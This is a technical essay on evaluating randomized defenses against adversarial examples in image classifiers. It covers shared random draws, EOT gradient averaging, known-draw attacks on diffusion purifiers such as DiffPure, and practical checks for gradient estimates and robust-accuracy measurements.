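Sharing draws helps less when the defense has jumps. In the earlier example, the loss is 2 if a random number $u$ is below $x$ and 0 otherwise. At $x = 0.5$, a finite difference with separate draws has variance $1/(2h^2) - 2$, and sharing $u$ reduces this to $2/h - 4$. For $h = 0.1$ the variance falls from 48 to 16, and for $h = 0.01$ from 4,998 to 196. The variance with sharing still grows as $h$ shrinks, because a jump is less likely to fall between the two points but produces a steeper slope when it does.

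### Attackers who can only send queries

An analysis in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* shows what happens when two queries use different draws. It considers a defense that answers each query with either the network's true loss $f$, with probability $p$, or an altered loss $\tilde f$. The attacker sends $x$ and $x + \mu u$, where $u$ is a random direction and $\mu$ sets the probe distance. Let $\lambda_1$ be 1 if the defense uses $f$ for the query at $x+\mu u$ and 0 if it uses $\tilde f$, and define $\lambda_2$ in the same way for the query at $x$. The gradient estimate is then

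$$\left[\lambda_1\frac{f(x+\mu u)-f(x)}{\mu} + (1-\lambda_1)\frac{\tilde f(x+\mu u)-\tilde f(x)}{\mu} + \frac{(\lambda_1-\lambda_2)\big(f(x)-\tilde f(x)\big)}{\mu}\right]u.$$

The first two terms measure the slope of one loss or the other. The last term is an error that occurs when the defense uses different losses for the two queries. If $f$ and $\tilde f$ differ by 0.05 at $x$, the error in the bracket has magnitude 5 at $\mu = 0.01$ and 50 at $\mu = 0.001$, while the slope stays about the same. The error is positive as often as negative, so it adds variance but no bias, and its contribution to the expected squared length of the estimate grows as $1/\mu^2$.

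A shared draw would make $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2$ and cancel the error exactly. The estimate would still mix the gradients of $f$ and $\tilde f$ in proportions $p$ and $1-p$, so sharing removes this source of noise but not the bias from the altered loss.

An attacker who can only query the defense can't arrange a shared draw. The random number generator runs on the defender's machine, and the attacker can't reset it or choose its seed. Sending both images in one request helps only if the defense uses the same draw for the whole request. Otherwise the attacker has to average repeated queries or use a larger probe distance, which increases the bias.

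The random switching appears only in the proof. The defense the researchers built is deterministic and always returns altered outputs, so this error term doesn't explain its results. They also tested a defense that adds fresh Gaussian noise to the logits at every query. With up to 1,000 queries per image, the noise cut a gradient-estimating attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 98.0% to 47.7%. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, the rate fell only from 87.1% to 76.0%, so fresh noise sometimes does little to stop such an attack.

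### Pairing noise with its opposite

Antithetic sampling pairs each noise sample $z$ with its opposite, $-z$. SecML-Torch's *Source code for secmlt.adv.evasion.modular_attacks.eot_gradient* does this with noise that the attacker adds to the image. For each pair, the code computes the loss at $x + sz$ and at $x - sz$, where $s$ is the noise level. It multiplies the difference by $z$ and averages over all pairs. If the user asks for an odd number of samples, the code also evaluates the image without noise. This evaluation counts toward the reported loss but not the gradient, so an even number is a better use of computation.

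A single noisy evaluation contains the whole loss, most of which says nothing about the slope. Subtracting the loss at the opposite point cancels that part, and it cancels curvature too. For the jump example at $x = 0.5$, the variances are as follows, with two runs of the defense in every case:

| Estimator | Separate draws | Shared draw |
|---|---|---|
| Finite difference, $h = 0.1$ | 48 | 16 |
| Two unrelated noise samples, $s = 0.1$ | 98 | 102 |
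| A noise sample and its opposite, $s = 0.1$ | 52 | 28 |

The middle row is an average of two estimates, so sharing the defense's draw makes it slightly worse. The other two rows are differences, so sharing the draw improves them.

SecML-Torch evaluates the positive and negative noise in separate calls and doesn't reset the defense's random numbers between them. This makes no difference for k-winners-take-all, which is deterministic. Against a stochastic classifier, the attacker would normally get the variance in the "separate draws" column. To get the lower variance, the attacker would have to reset the seed before the second call.

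If the defense itself adds Gaussian noise, the attacker could also average the exact gradients for a noise sample and its opposite. This gives a less noisy estimate than two independent draws if the gradients have negative covariance, meaning their errors tend to point in opposite directions, and a noisier one if the covariance is positive.

### One fixed set of draws for the whole attack

*Gradient-based stochastic optimization methods in Bayesian experimental design* (2012) describes sample average approximation as fixing the noise throughout the optimization, which turns a random problem into a deterministic one. This is attractive to an attacker because the loss no longer changes from run to run, every comparison uses common random numbers, and step-size rules work as they would on an ordinary network.

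But the attack can overfit to its draws. Let $\hat J_n$ be the average loss over $n$ fixed draws and $J$ the true expected loss. For any fixed perturbation $\delta$, the largest value of $\hat J_n$ is at least $\hat J_n(\delta)$, whose mean is $J(\delta)$. It follows that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_\delta \hat J_n(\delta)\big] \;\ge\; \max_\delta J(\delta) \;\ge\; J(\hat\delta),$$

where $\hat\delta$ is the perturbation that maximizes $\hat J_n$. On its own draws, the attack looks on average at least as strong as the best possible attack, but on fresh draws it can't be stronger.

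The pixel example shows how large this gap can be. The pixel's mean derivative is a tenth of its standard deviation across draws, and the loss is linear in the pixel. The attack moves the pixel to the limit in whichever direction raises the average loss on the fixed draws. As a share of the best possible gain in expected loss, the average results are:

| Fixed draws | Gain on the same draws | Gain on fresh draws |
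|---|---|---|
| 1 | 802% | 8% |
| 20 | 196% | 35% |
| 100 | 117% | 68% |
| 400 | 101% | 95% |

With 20 fixed draws, the attack appears almost twice as strong as the best possible attack, but it achieves only about a third of the possible gain. More steps don't help, because the draws contain no further information. In the earlier version of this example, an attack with 20 fresh draws per step moved the pixel an average of 88% of the way to its best position.

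*Bias Reduction in Sample-Based Optimization* (2021) notes that the over-optimism always shrinks as the sample grows, but finds that it can remain significant even for large samples. *Instance-optimal stochastic convex optimization* (2026) gives a one-dimensional problem where the expected squared error of sample average approximation is infinite at every sample size. The true objective is bowl-shaped, but there is always a small chance that the sampled objective curves downward and has no minimum. The perturbation limit protects an attacker from infinite errors, but the fixed draws can still lead the attack to the wrong edge of the allowed range.

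The attacker can average the loss on the fixed draws over several independent runs and compare it with the loss on fresh draws to get a range that should contain the best possible expected loss. This works only if each run finds the true maximum for its draws, which PGD on a neural network can't guarantee.

Liu and Wei tested the extreme case, a single fixed draw, on a diffusion purifier. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, they built perturbations for one draw and tested them on another. Robust accuracy was 77.4%, compared with about 86% without an attack and 23.7% when the test used the attack's own draw. Keeping one draw gave a weaker attack than PGD with draws that changed during the attack, which left 71.9% accuracy, or EOT, which left 59.3%. On ImageNet, perturbations built with BPDA for one draw left 66.3% accuracy on another, about 2 points below the accuracy without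 an attack.

Perturbations built for two different draws had a mean correlation of only 0.08, and an EOT perturbation had a correlation of only 0.17 with one built for a particular draw. Liu and Wei didn't test fixed sets of 20 or 100 draws, which should overfit less.

In the pseudocode for their 2019 attack on randomized smoothing, Salman and colleagues sample the noise for each image once, before the first step, and reuse it at every step. The only reason they give is that this intuitively "helps to stabilize the attack process", and they report no comparison with sampling new noise at each step.

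They developed the attack partly for adversarial training, where reuse makes more sense. The network trained on the same noisy copies that the attack had used, so the perturbation didn't have to work on new noise. That justification doesn't apply to an evaluation, because the smoothed classifier predicts from fresh noise. With one noise sample, their attack was weaker than ordinary PGD on the network without noise. It grew stronger with more samples, up to about 128. Either overfitting or ordinary gradient noise would produce this pattern.

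Retrospective approximation is a compromise between fixed and fresh draws. In *A Retrospective Approximation Approach for Smooth Stochastic Optimization* (2021), the optimizer takes several steps on one sample and then continues from the same point with a new sample. An attacker could, for example, use the same 20 draws for ten steps and then replace them. Step-size rules would work normally within each set of ten steps, and the attack would still use new draws as it went on.

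### Fixing the order of the transformations

In the fixed-order attack described earlier, Sitawarin and colleagues used the same order of transformations for all the draws in a step, but left random the strength of each transformation and whether it was applied. Fixing the order lowered robust accuracy from 70.8% to 51.4% and the variance of the signed gradients from 0.97 to 0.94.

The drop in variance is more important than it looks. Pure noise would give a variance of almost exactly 1, so the signal is in the gap below 1, which doubled from 0.03 to 0.06. If all coordinates behaved alike, a single draw would now have the more common sign 62% of the time instead of 59%.

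The researchers call the new estimate biased, and for any one order it is. But their algorithm samples new transformations at every step, so for the mean loss this bias averages out over the possible orders. What remains is extra variance. Let $V_o$ be the variance of the mean gradient between orders, and $V_w$ the average variance within an order. The average of $n$ draws then has variance

$$\frac{V_o + V_w}{n} \ \text{ with separate orders}, \qquad V_o + \frac{V_w}{n} \ \text{ with a shared order}.$$

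If $V_o = 1$, $V_w = 9$ and $n = 10$, sharing the order raises the variance from 1.0 to 1.9. The reported fall in variance doesn't contradict this, because the reported variance is the spread of the sampled gradients around their own mean, which presumably leaves out the differences between orders when all the samples share one.

Lower variance in the overall gradient therefore can't explain why the attack became so much stronger, but the signed steps may. Gradients for different orders can largely cancel, leaving the sign of their average mostly noise. When all the draws in a step use the same order, their gradients agree more often, so the step makes progress on that order, and later steps work on others. This would resemble ARC, which attacks the members of an ensemble one at a time, but nobody seems to have tested the explanation.

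Besides strengthening the attack on this defense, sharing the order reduced computing time, because the attack could apply each transformation to all the draws in one batch.

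## What an attack that knows the draw can and cannot show

An evaluator who can save a defense's random draws can also give them to the attacker. In a known-draw attack, the attacker builds a perturbation for one draw, and the defense classifies the perturbed image with the same draw. For this attacker, the defense is a deterministic network. The attacker doesn't need to average gradients over many draws, because every backward pass returns the gradient for the draw the defense will use.

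Real attackers seldom know the draw, although Yiming Liu and colleagues point out that someone who knows the seed of the defense's random number generator would. Evaluators use the attack mainly as a diagnostic, to measure how much robustness remains without the randomness. The noise has to repeat exactly in every run. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei compute a separate seed for each image and each purification step, so the noise varies between images but stays the same whenever an image is run again.

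Knowing the draw removes the variance of the gradient estimate but not its bias. *PurSAMERE* (2026), which proposes a new purifier, fixes the seed for both the defense and the attack but computes gradients with BPDA. Such a test can still overstate robustness, as tests with BPDA did for the purifiers discussed earlier.

### An inequality between two attackers

Let $\ell(\delta,\theta)$ be 1 if perturbation $\delta$ fools the defense on draw $\theta$, and 0 otherwise. An attacker who knows the draw can choose a new $\delta$ for each $\theta$. Other attackers have to choose one $\delta$ for all draws. Their best success rates satisfy

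$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\max_\delta \ell(\delta,\theta)\big] \;\ge\; \max_\delta\, \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\ell(\delta,\theta)\big].$$

To prove this, let $\delta'$ be any single perturbation. On every draw, the best perturbation for that draw does at least as well as $\delta'$, so the left side is at least $\mathbb{E}_\theta[\ell(\delta',\theta)]$. This holds for every $\delta'$, including the one that maximizes this expectation. The proof also works if $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss.

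Now let $A_{\text{EOT}}$ be the robust accuracy under an EOT attack, $A_{\text{known}}$ the robust accuracy under a perfect known-draw attack, and $A_{\text{best}}$ the robust accuracy under the best possible single perturbation for each image. Then

$$A_{\text{EOT}} - A_{\text{known}} = \underbrace{(A_{\text{EOT}} - A_{\text{best}})}_{\text{weakness of the attack}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{best}} - A_{\text{known}})}_{\text{uncertainty about the draw}}.$$

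Neither term can be negative. Better gradients, a better objective or more steps can shrink the weakness term. The uncertainty term would remain even if the attacker knew every gradient exactly, so no gradient estimator can shrink it. Comparing EOT with a known-draw attack measures only the sum of the two terms.

### Two draws with opposite weak directions

Suppose the image is a single number, to which the attacker can add any $\delta$ between −1 and 1. The defense uses draw A or draw B with equal probability. The true class's logit minus the wrong class's is $1-2\delta$ in draw A and $1+2\delta$ in draw B.

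An attacker who knows the draw always succeeds, by choosing $\delta = 1$ for A and $\delta = -1$ for B. Fooling A takes a perturbation above 0.5 and fooling B takes one below −0.5, so no single perturbation can succeed more than half the time. An EOT attack that starts at the unaltered image never moves, even with unlimited draws, because the gradients for the two draws cancel exactly at $\delta = 0$. Robust accuracy therefore stays at 100%, which is 100 points higher than under the known-draw attack. Of those points, 50 come from the EOT attack's weakness, since the best single perturbation would succeed half the time, and 50 come from uncertainty about the draw.

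A random start fixes the weakness here. The mean cross-entropy is 0.31 at the center and 0.68 at either end, so the attack moves to one end and succeeds half the time. Averaging logits wouldn't help, because the mean logit difference is 1 everywhere. With the random start, the gap is 50 points, all of it due to uncertainty. The defense is the same in both cases, and an evaluator can't tell from the size of the gap alone which case applies.

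Dbouk and Shanbhag's *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* implies that, for any two equally likely classifiers, the uncertainty term is exactly half the share of images on which the attacker can fool each classifier but not both with the same perturbation. In the example, that share is 100%.

If there are $M$ equally likely draws, a perturbation that fools the classifier on one draw succeeds whenever that draw comes up. The best single perturbation therefore succeeds at least $1/M$ as often as an attack that knows the draw, and Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that no better general bound exists. Two draws can at most halve the attacker's success rate. But a diffusion purifier has a practically unlimited number of draws, so the bound is close to zero. Even if an attack that knows the draw always succeeds, the best single perturbation might fool the purifier almost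 never or every time.

### Known-draw results on diffusion purification

Two groups have measured the gap on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 8/255. Yiming Liu and colleagues published their study in 2024 and revised it in 2025, while Liu and Wei published theirs in 2025 and revised it in 2026. Both used exact gradients and a discrete diffusion model that adds noise in the forward process and removes it in the reverse process, adding a little new noise at each reverse step. The EOT attack of Yiming Liu and colleagues took 20 steps with 10 draws each, and that of Liu and Wei took 40 steps with 15 draws each. Robust accuracy was:

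| Attack | Liu and colleagues | Liu and Wei |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9% | 86.0% |
| One fresh draw per step | 60.3% | 71.9% |
| EOT | 47.3% | 59.3% |
| Forward noise known | 45.4% | not tested |
| Reverse noise known | 35.3% | not tested |
| Whole draw known | 16.8% | 23.7% |

Each study used about 1,000 images, so sampling error is around 1.5 points, far less than the 30- and 36-point gaps between EOT and the known-draw attack.

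An attacker who knows only the forward noise lowers robustness by just 2 points, and one who knows only the reverse noise lowers it by 12, but one who knows both lowers it by 30. Either source of noise therefore protects a good part of the robustness as long as the attacker doesn't know it. Yiming Liu and colleagues also tested a purifier that adds noise only in the forward process, and it lost almost all its robustness once the attacker knew that noise.

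The known-draw attack is most informative about the purifier itself. Liu and Wei measured how much a purifier with fixed noise shrinks a small random perturbation. They used this shrinkage and the classifier's sensitivity to predict known-draw robust accuracy for three ways of running the diffusion model. The predictions were 26.0%, 40.9% and 10.6%, and the measured values were 23.7%, 34.9% and 10.9%. So the accuracy that survives a known-draw attack seems to come from the purifier shrinking perturbations. The disagreement is about the accuracy that the attack removes.

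### Is the gap gradient masking?

Liu and Wei call the accuracy under the known-draw attack "bona fide" robustness and attribute the gap to gradient masking. They describe EOT as a transfer attack, because it optimizes against an average over draws while the defense uses a single draw. As evidence, they cite the low correlations between an EOT perturbation and a known-draw one (0.17) and between known-draw perturbations for two different draws (0.08).

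The description is accurate, but it applies to every attacker who doesn't know the draw. Such an attacker needs a perturbation that works on unseen draws, and the mean loss is the expected loss on one unseen draw. EOT is therefore not flawed merely because it does worse than the known-draw attack.

The correlations also look different once we ask how high they could be. Let $a_\theta$ be the known-draw perturbation for draw $\theta$, scaled to length 1, and let $v$ be any other perturbation of length 1. If $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are independent draws, then

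$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\langle v, a_\theta\rangle = \langle v, \mathbb{E}_\theta\, a_\theta\rangle \le \|\mathbb{E}_\theta\, a_\theta\| = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\langle a_\theta, a_{\theta'}\rangle} \approx \sqrt{0.082} \approx 0.29.$$

No single perturbation can have an average correlation above about 0.29 with these known-draw perturbations. EOT's 0.17 is well below that, so a better attack could improve on it. But an attacker who doesn't know the draw can't close most of the gap between 0.17 and 1. Correlation is only a rough guide to success, though, since a perturbation may fool a draw without resembling the one PGD found for it.

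Liu and Wei's geometric model supports the same conclusion. In it, a perturbation fools a draw once its component along that draw's weak direction passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold corresponds to a correlation of 0.3 and the weak directions of different draws are perpendicular. The squared correlations of one perturbation with these directions add up to at most 1, so the perturbation can fool at most 11 draws, even if the defense has thousands. The uncertainty term can therefore be large in this model without gradient masking.

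There is also good evidence that their EOT attack was weak. Its step size was one thirtieth of the perturbation limit, or about 0.27/255. In 40 steps, a pixel can move 10.7/255 if its gradient sign is always right, which is enough to reach the limit, but it moves only about 3.6/255 on average if the sign is right two thirds of the time. The small steps therefore hindered the noisy attacks but hardly affected the known-draw attack.

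Their distance measurements support this. A perturbation with every pixel value at the limit has a Euclidean length of 1.74. Their EOT perturbations averaged 1.19, and those from PGD with one fresh draw per step averaged 1.08. Uniform random noise within the limit has a length of 1.00, so the one-draw attack moved images barely farther than random noise would. Larger steps may be one reason Yiming Liu and colleagues reached 47.3% with EOT on a similar purifier, using a third as many gradient computations.

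### Does the randomness itself protect?

Yiming Liu and colleagues interpret their own gap in nearly the opposite way. They argue that randomness gives real protection, because even an accurate mean gradient may not point in the most effective direction for the draw the defense uses. The uncertainty term represents this effect. They also found that the EOT direction became more similar to the known-draw direction as they averaged more draws, but more and more slowly. A maximum similarity well below 1 would produce this slowing.

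In their most direct test, the attacker knew 128 draws at once. They averaged the gradients over all 128 draws and used the sign of the average as a single attack direction. Across 128 images, the loss rose much less along this direction than along the direction for one known draw. Sampling noise can't explain the difference, because the attacker had the exact mean gradient for these draws.

But the test used only one gradient, computed at the unaltered image, and followed it in a straight line. In the two-draw example, that gradient is zero even though some perturbation succeeds half the time. An attack with many steps might have found a much better perturbation for the 128 draws. The test also measured loss, not accuracy, so it doesn't show how many of the 30 points are due to uncertainty.

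At least 6 of the 30 points came from the weakness of the smaller attack. When the same researchers used 200 steps and 20 draws per step, robust accuracy fell from 47.3% to 41.0%. An even stronger attack might lower it further.

The same ambiguity affects their advice to defenders, which is to raise the variance of the attacker's gradients. When they added an extra random step to DiffPure's reverse process, robust accuracy against the same attack, with 10 draws per step, rose from 56.0% to 59.8%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 89.3% to 85.3%. More variance weakens an attack with a fixed amount of computation even if the best perturbation is as effective as before, so an attacker with more computation might cancel the gain.

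### Freezing the defense's seed

A third position is that the randomness was never important. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) made three random defenses deterministic by resetting the seed before each prediction, then attacked both versions of each. An energy-based defense was about equally robust either way, and so was randomized smoothing, as long as each prediction combined at least about five noisy copies of the input.

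The smoothing result is consistent with the inequality. A prediction that combines many draws hardly depends on which draws they are, so knowing them helps the attacker little. The result is weaker evidence about a purifier that classifies each image from a single draw.

DiffPure's robust accuracy fell from 88% to 67% when Lucas and colleagues fixed its randomness to a single seed. When they let the defense cycle through several seeds, robust accuracy was 83% with two and 88% with three. They conclude that most of the robustness comes from deterministic denoising.

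The rise in robust accuracy from 67% with one seed to 88% with three could reflect conflicting weak directions, a weak attack, or both. Suppose an attacker builds a perturbation for one of two seeds and ignores the other. Even if the ignored seed never leads to a mistake, robust accuracy is at most the average of 67% and 100%, or 83.5%. With three seeds, the same strategy leaves at most 89%. The measured values were 83% and 88%, so the attack did about as well as one that worked for a single seed and had no effect on the others. If the purifier also misclassifies a tenth of unaltered images, ignoring one of two seeds would leave about 79%, making that strategy stronger than the attack that was tested.

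The 67% is also unlikely to be a good estimate of deterministic robustness. Lucas and colleagues used DiffPure's published code, and the 88% they measured for the random version is more than 40 points above the robustness later measured with exact gradients. They describe the initial noise as the only random part of DiffPure, but the reverse process adds noise too, and it isn't clear whether their seed fixed that noise. The two later studies used exact gradients and gave the attack the whole draw, and they measured 16.8% and 23.7% robustness on similar purifiers.

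Theory offers only limited support for the idea that making a classifier deterministic does not weaken it. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Heredia et al., 2023) proves that for any random classifier with two classes, some deterministic classifier does better. That classifier need not be the same defense with its seed fixed. In the two-draw example, the attacker always wins if either draw is fixed. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (2025) adds that the existing results for two classes do not carry over to problems with more classes, such as CIFAR-10, which has ten.

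A better way to remove the randomness is to freeze many draws and take a majority vote. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) samples the draws in advance and proves that the resulting classifier can keep the random classifier's performance. For example, suppose a defense has three equally likely draws, and an attacker can fool any one of them but never two with the same perturbation. Freezing one draw leaves 0% robust accuracy against an attacker who knows it, and choosing a draw at random leaves 67%. A majority vote of all three is always right, even if the attacker knows every draw.

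Lucas and colleagues' argument against randomness is stronger when the attacker can try again. A perturbation that fools the classifier half the time has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. The protection that randomness provides therefore depends on keeping the draws secret and limiting the number of attempts.

### An experiment that would separate the two terms

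An evaluator can separate weakness from uncertainty by restricting the defense to a few draws. Suppose the evaluator saves 16 draws for each image, lets the defense pick one of them at random, and gives all 16 to the attacker. The attacker can then compute the exact mean gradient and count exactly how many draws a perturbation fools. Three attacks are needed:

1. A known-draw attack on each of the 16 draws separately, with the results averaged.
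2. The strongest available attack on all 16 together. It should use exact mean gradients, several random starts and starts from each known-draw perturbation, and keep whichever result fools the most draws.
3. An ordinary EOT attack that samples from the same 16 draws.

The difference in robust accuracy between the ordinary EOT attack and the joint attack measures the ordinary attack's weakness. The difference between the joint attack and the known-draw attack measures the effect of the attacker's uncertainty about the draw, provided the joint attack finds the best perturbation. With 200 steps, the joint attack takes 3,200 gradient computations per start, fewer than the 4,000 that the largest attacks on purifiers already use.

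Testing the joint perturbations on fresh draws extends the result to the full defense. For any fixed set of draws, the best possible attack's result lies between a perfect attack's average results on its own draws and on fresh ones. If a perfect joint attack left an average of 35% robust accuracy on its own 16 draws and 45% on fresh ones, the best possible attack would leave between 35% and 45%. If the known-draw attack left 17%, at least 18 points of the gap would come from uncertainty about the draw, which no gradient estimator could remove.

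The range narrows as the number of draws grows, because the average success of a perfect joint attack on its own draws can only fall. PGD isn't guaranteed to find a perfect attack, so the lower end of the range is only as reliable as PGD's search. None of the three studies ran this experiment. The test with 128 known draws came closest, and repeating it with a full multi-step attack and reporting robust accuracy would do much to settle the dispute.

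## Checking the estimator and the finished attack

An attack can be weak because its derivative is wrong, its gradient estimate is too noisy or it takes too few steps. An evaluator can test for these problems in order, starting with the derivative, because averaging more draws of a wrong gradient wastes computation. The evaluator can then check the spread of the estimate, the number of steps and draws, and the score of the finished images on draws the attack never used.

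### Compare the gradient with finite differences

The evaluator can save one draw $\theta$ and run the defense with it twice on the same image. The two losses should be identical. If they differ, some of the randomness is still changing between runs, and the evaluator has to fix that first.

Then choose a direction $u$ of length 1 and check that

$$\frac{L(x+hu;\theta)-L(x-hu;\theta)}{2h} \approx u\cdot\nabla_x L(x;\theta),$$

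where the right-hand side uses the gradient from the attack code. Try several values of $h$. If rounding puts each loss off by up to a millionth, the slope on the left can be off by 0.001 at $h = 0.001$ and by 0.1 at $h = 0.00001$. A large $h$ adds error from curvature, so look for a range of $h$ where the slope hardly changes.

The check needs several random directions as well as the direction of the computed gradient. Suppose the true gradient is $(1,1)$, but the code leaves out a path and returns $(1,0)$. Both gradients give a slope of 1 along $(1,0)$, so the error doesn't show there, but it would in almost any other direction. On a CIFAR-10 image, the slope in a random direction is typically only about 1/55 of the gradient's length, so double precision helps.

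Du and colleagues compared their checkpointed gradients with those from ordinary backpropagation. That test finds mistakes in the memory-saving code but misses any gradient path that both versions omit. Finite differences can reveal such an omission because they use only the defense's outputs.

The kind of mismatch points to the cause:

- If the computed gradient is zero and the finite difference isn't, something blocks the backward pass, such as a rounding step or disabled second derivatives.
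- If the two slopes differ by about the same amount at every reasonable $h$, the code probably omits a path or differentiates a different function.
- If the finite difference swings wildly as $h$ shrinks, the loss has jumps, and the attacker should smooth it.

BPDA will fail this check by design. The mismatch is still useful, because its average over many draws estimates the bias along $u$.

A defense with jumps can also pass the check when it shouldn't. In the earlier example, the loss is 2 if a random number is below $x$ and 0 otherwise. On one draw with a tiny $h$, both methods almost always give a slope of 0, although the expected loss has a slope of 2. So the evaluator should also compare the mean loss at $x+hu$ and $x-hu$ over many shared draws, with $h$ about as large as an attack step. In the example, 400 shared draws with $h = 0.05$ give a slope of 2, which is clearly above 0 given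 the standard error of 0.3.

The energy-based purifier with leaky ReLU activations probably needs this wider test. Its energy gradient is constant between kinks and jumps across them, so the exact derivative of a purification step leaves out the jumps.

### Measure how well independent batches agree

The next check uses two gradient estimates for the same image, $\hat g_A$ and $\hat g_B$, each computed from its own $n$ draws. It covers the unaltered image and points from the middle and end of a trial attack, since the noise can change along the way. Two batches of 20 draws at three points on ten images take 1,200 gradient computations, while a 200-step attack with 20 draws per step needs 4,000 for one image.

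Let $r = \sigma^2/\|\mu\|^2$ be the variance of one draw divided by the squared length of the mean gradient. In many dimensions, the cosine similarity between the batches is about

$$c \approx \frac{1}{1+r/n},$$

and each batch has a cosine similarity of about $\sqrt c$ with the mean gradient, which nobody can compute exactly. If two 20-draw batches have a similarity of 0.17, each has a similarity of about 0.41 with the mean gradient. Solving for $r$ gives about 98, so reaching 0.71 would take about 98 draws.

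Sitawarin and colleagues instead compared each single-draw gradient with the mean of all the sampled gradients, including itself. Including it overstates agreement. If the gradients are pure noise, the expected cosine similarity between one of $n$ samples and their mean is about $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.32 for ten samples. Independent batches of pure noise have a similarity of zero on average, although a single pair on a CIFAR-10 image can easily differ from zero by 0.02 to 0.04. The single-draw measure can still rank attacks that use the same number of samples.

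Sign agreement between two batches also needs to be converted into the fraction of signs each batch has right. If each batch has the correct sign with probability $p$, and all pixels behave alike, the batches agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. Agreement of 56%, which is close to the 50% expected by chance, therefore means that each batch has about 67% of the signs right, and agreement of 73% means that each has about 84% right.

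Raw gradient variance is a poor way to compare objectives because it depends on the gradient's scale. Multiplying the loss by 10 multiplies the variance by 100 but leaves every signed step unchanged. Cross-entropy also changes the gradient's scale. With two classes, if a draw gives the true class a probability of 0.999, its cross-entropy gradient is one thousandth as long as its log-odds gradient. The variance can then be a million times smaller even though the direction is just as noisy.

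Dividing by the squared length of the mean gradient, $\|\mu\|^2$, removes the effect of scale. The squared length of $\hat g_A$ overestimates this quantity because noise adds $\sigma^2/n$ to it on average. With $r = 100$ and 20 draws, the estimate averages six times $\|\mu\|^2$. The dot product $\hat g_A\cdot\hat g_B$ avoids this bias, since it averages to exactly $\|\mu\|^2$. Sitawarin and colleagues instead handle scale by taking signs before they compute the variance.

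For signed attacks, an even more direct measure is

$$\mathrm{sign}(\hat g_A)\cdot \hat g_B .$$

Batch B's noise is independent of batch A's signs, so this is an unbiased estimate of how fast the objective rises, to first order, along the step batch A would take. Two attack objectives can be compared by computing $\hat g_A$ with each in turn, while always computing $\hat g_B$ with one fixed objective, such as the mean probability of a wrong label.

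If gradient estimates from different batches hardly agree, the attacker needs more draws, smaller steps, more momentum, or a less noisy objective such as the margin on mean logits. If they agree well but the attack is weak, more draws won't help much. The objective may not match attack success, the step size may be wrong, or the derivative may be biased. For example, BPDA with the identity can give estimates that agree perfectly across batches but point in the wrong direction.

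### Raise steps and draws separately

Now run the attack on a few hundred images. Double the steps with the draws fixed, then double the draws with the steps fixed, and retune the step size each time. The two changes in robust accuracy suggest what to do next:

| More steps | More draws | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower accuracy | No change | Attack too short | More steps |
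| No change | Lower accuracy | Noise | More draws, smaller steps or momentum |
| Lower accuracy | Lower accuracy | Too little computation | More of both |
| No change | No change | Convergence, bias or a poor objective | Better derivatives, another objective, new starting points |

One can judge whether a change is real by counting the images on which the two attacks differ. With 500 images and robust accuracy near 50%, each result has a standard error of 2.2 points. But if the longer attack succeeds on 25 images where the shorter one failed, and fails on 5 where the shorter one succeeded, the difference is 4 points with a standard error of only about 1.1.

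The last row of the table is the hardest to interpret. Under the mean-loss attack of Sitawarin and colleagues, accuracy leveled off above 70%, but another attack reduced the same defense's accuracy to 6.3%.

Biased derivatives can produce the same plateau. Lee and Kim attacked a version of DiffPure that removes noise without adding any back. With 200 steps and 20 draws per step, robust accuracy was 70.5% under the adjoint method and 36.0% under ordinary backpropagation. Someone who used only the adjoint method could have added draws indefinitely without discovering that accuracy could fall another 34 points.

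When the gradient is an approximation, its accuracy is a third quantity to vary. Lee and Kim attacked the usual DiffPure, which uses 100 denoising steps, with a shorter purification chain in the attack. Robust accuracy was 62.9% with 4 steps, 50.1% with 10 and 46.8% with 20. It was still falling at 20 steps, so the gradient was probably still biased.

Raising the perturbation limit also tests whether a plateau is real. At a limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same gray, so a perfect attack would leave accuracy at no more than 10% on ten equally common classes. One defense paper reported nearly 40% accuracy at that limit, which Tramèr and colleagues call a telltale sign of gradient masking. Their attack reduced the defense's accuracy to 5% at a limit of 0.031.

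They also warn that even a perfect optimizer could fail if the loss doesn't measure success. An evaluator can check for this by tracking loss and accuracy on fresh draws. If the loss keeps rising while accuracy stays flat, the objective needs changing. If the loss rises only on the draws used in the attack, the perturbation is overfitting to them, and the attacker should replace them more often. A known-draw attack can also help, since it removes the noise but leaves any bias.

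### Score the saved images on fresh draws

The attack should save its final images so that a separate program can run the defense on them with new random numbers and the defense's own decision rule. Du and colleagues organize their evaluation this way, so they can change the number of draws per prediction without repeating the attack. For the energy-based purifier, rescoring took 27 seconds per image, compared with 13 minutes for a standard evaluation.

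In their three trials on the same 60 images, more draws per prediction gave steadier results:

| Draws per prediction | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.3% | 56.7% | 58.3% | 5.4 points |
| 30 | 55.0% | 58.3% | 60.0% | 2.5 points |
| 50 | 55.0% | 56.7% | 58.3% | 1.7 points |

Each of the 60 images counts for 1.7 points, so the range shrank from six images to two. Three trials give only a rough idea of the spread, and they don't measure the error of about 6 points that comes from choosing these particular images.

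Du and colleagues chose 50 draws for CIFAR-10 after checking, in repeated trials, how clearly the correct class's logit was separated from the highest logit of any wrong class. Other defenses may need a different number.

Using more draws per prediction also changes the defense. If a perturbed image gets the right label in 60% of single draws, a majority vote of 51 draws gets it right about 93% of the time. If the real defense uses one draw, the evaluator should also use one draw per prediction, repeat the test many times and average the accuracies.

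Rescoring can change a published result considerably. DiffPure's robust accuracy under DiffAttack rose from the reported 46.9% to 61.6% with 50 draws per prediction. Du and colleagues measured 55.5% with one draw, so many of the attack's single-draw successes were probably chance errors that averaging removed.

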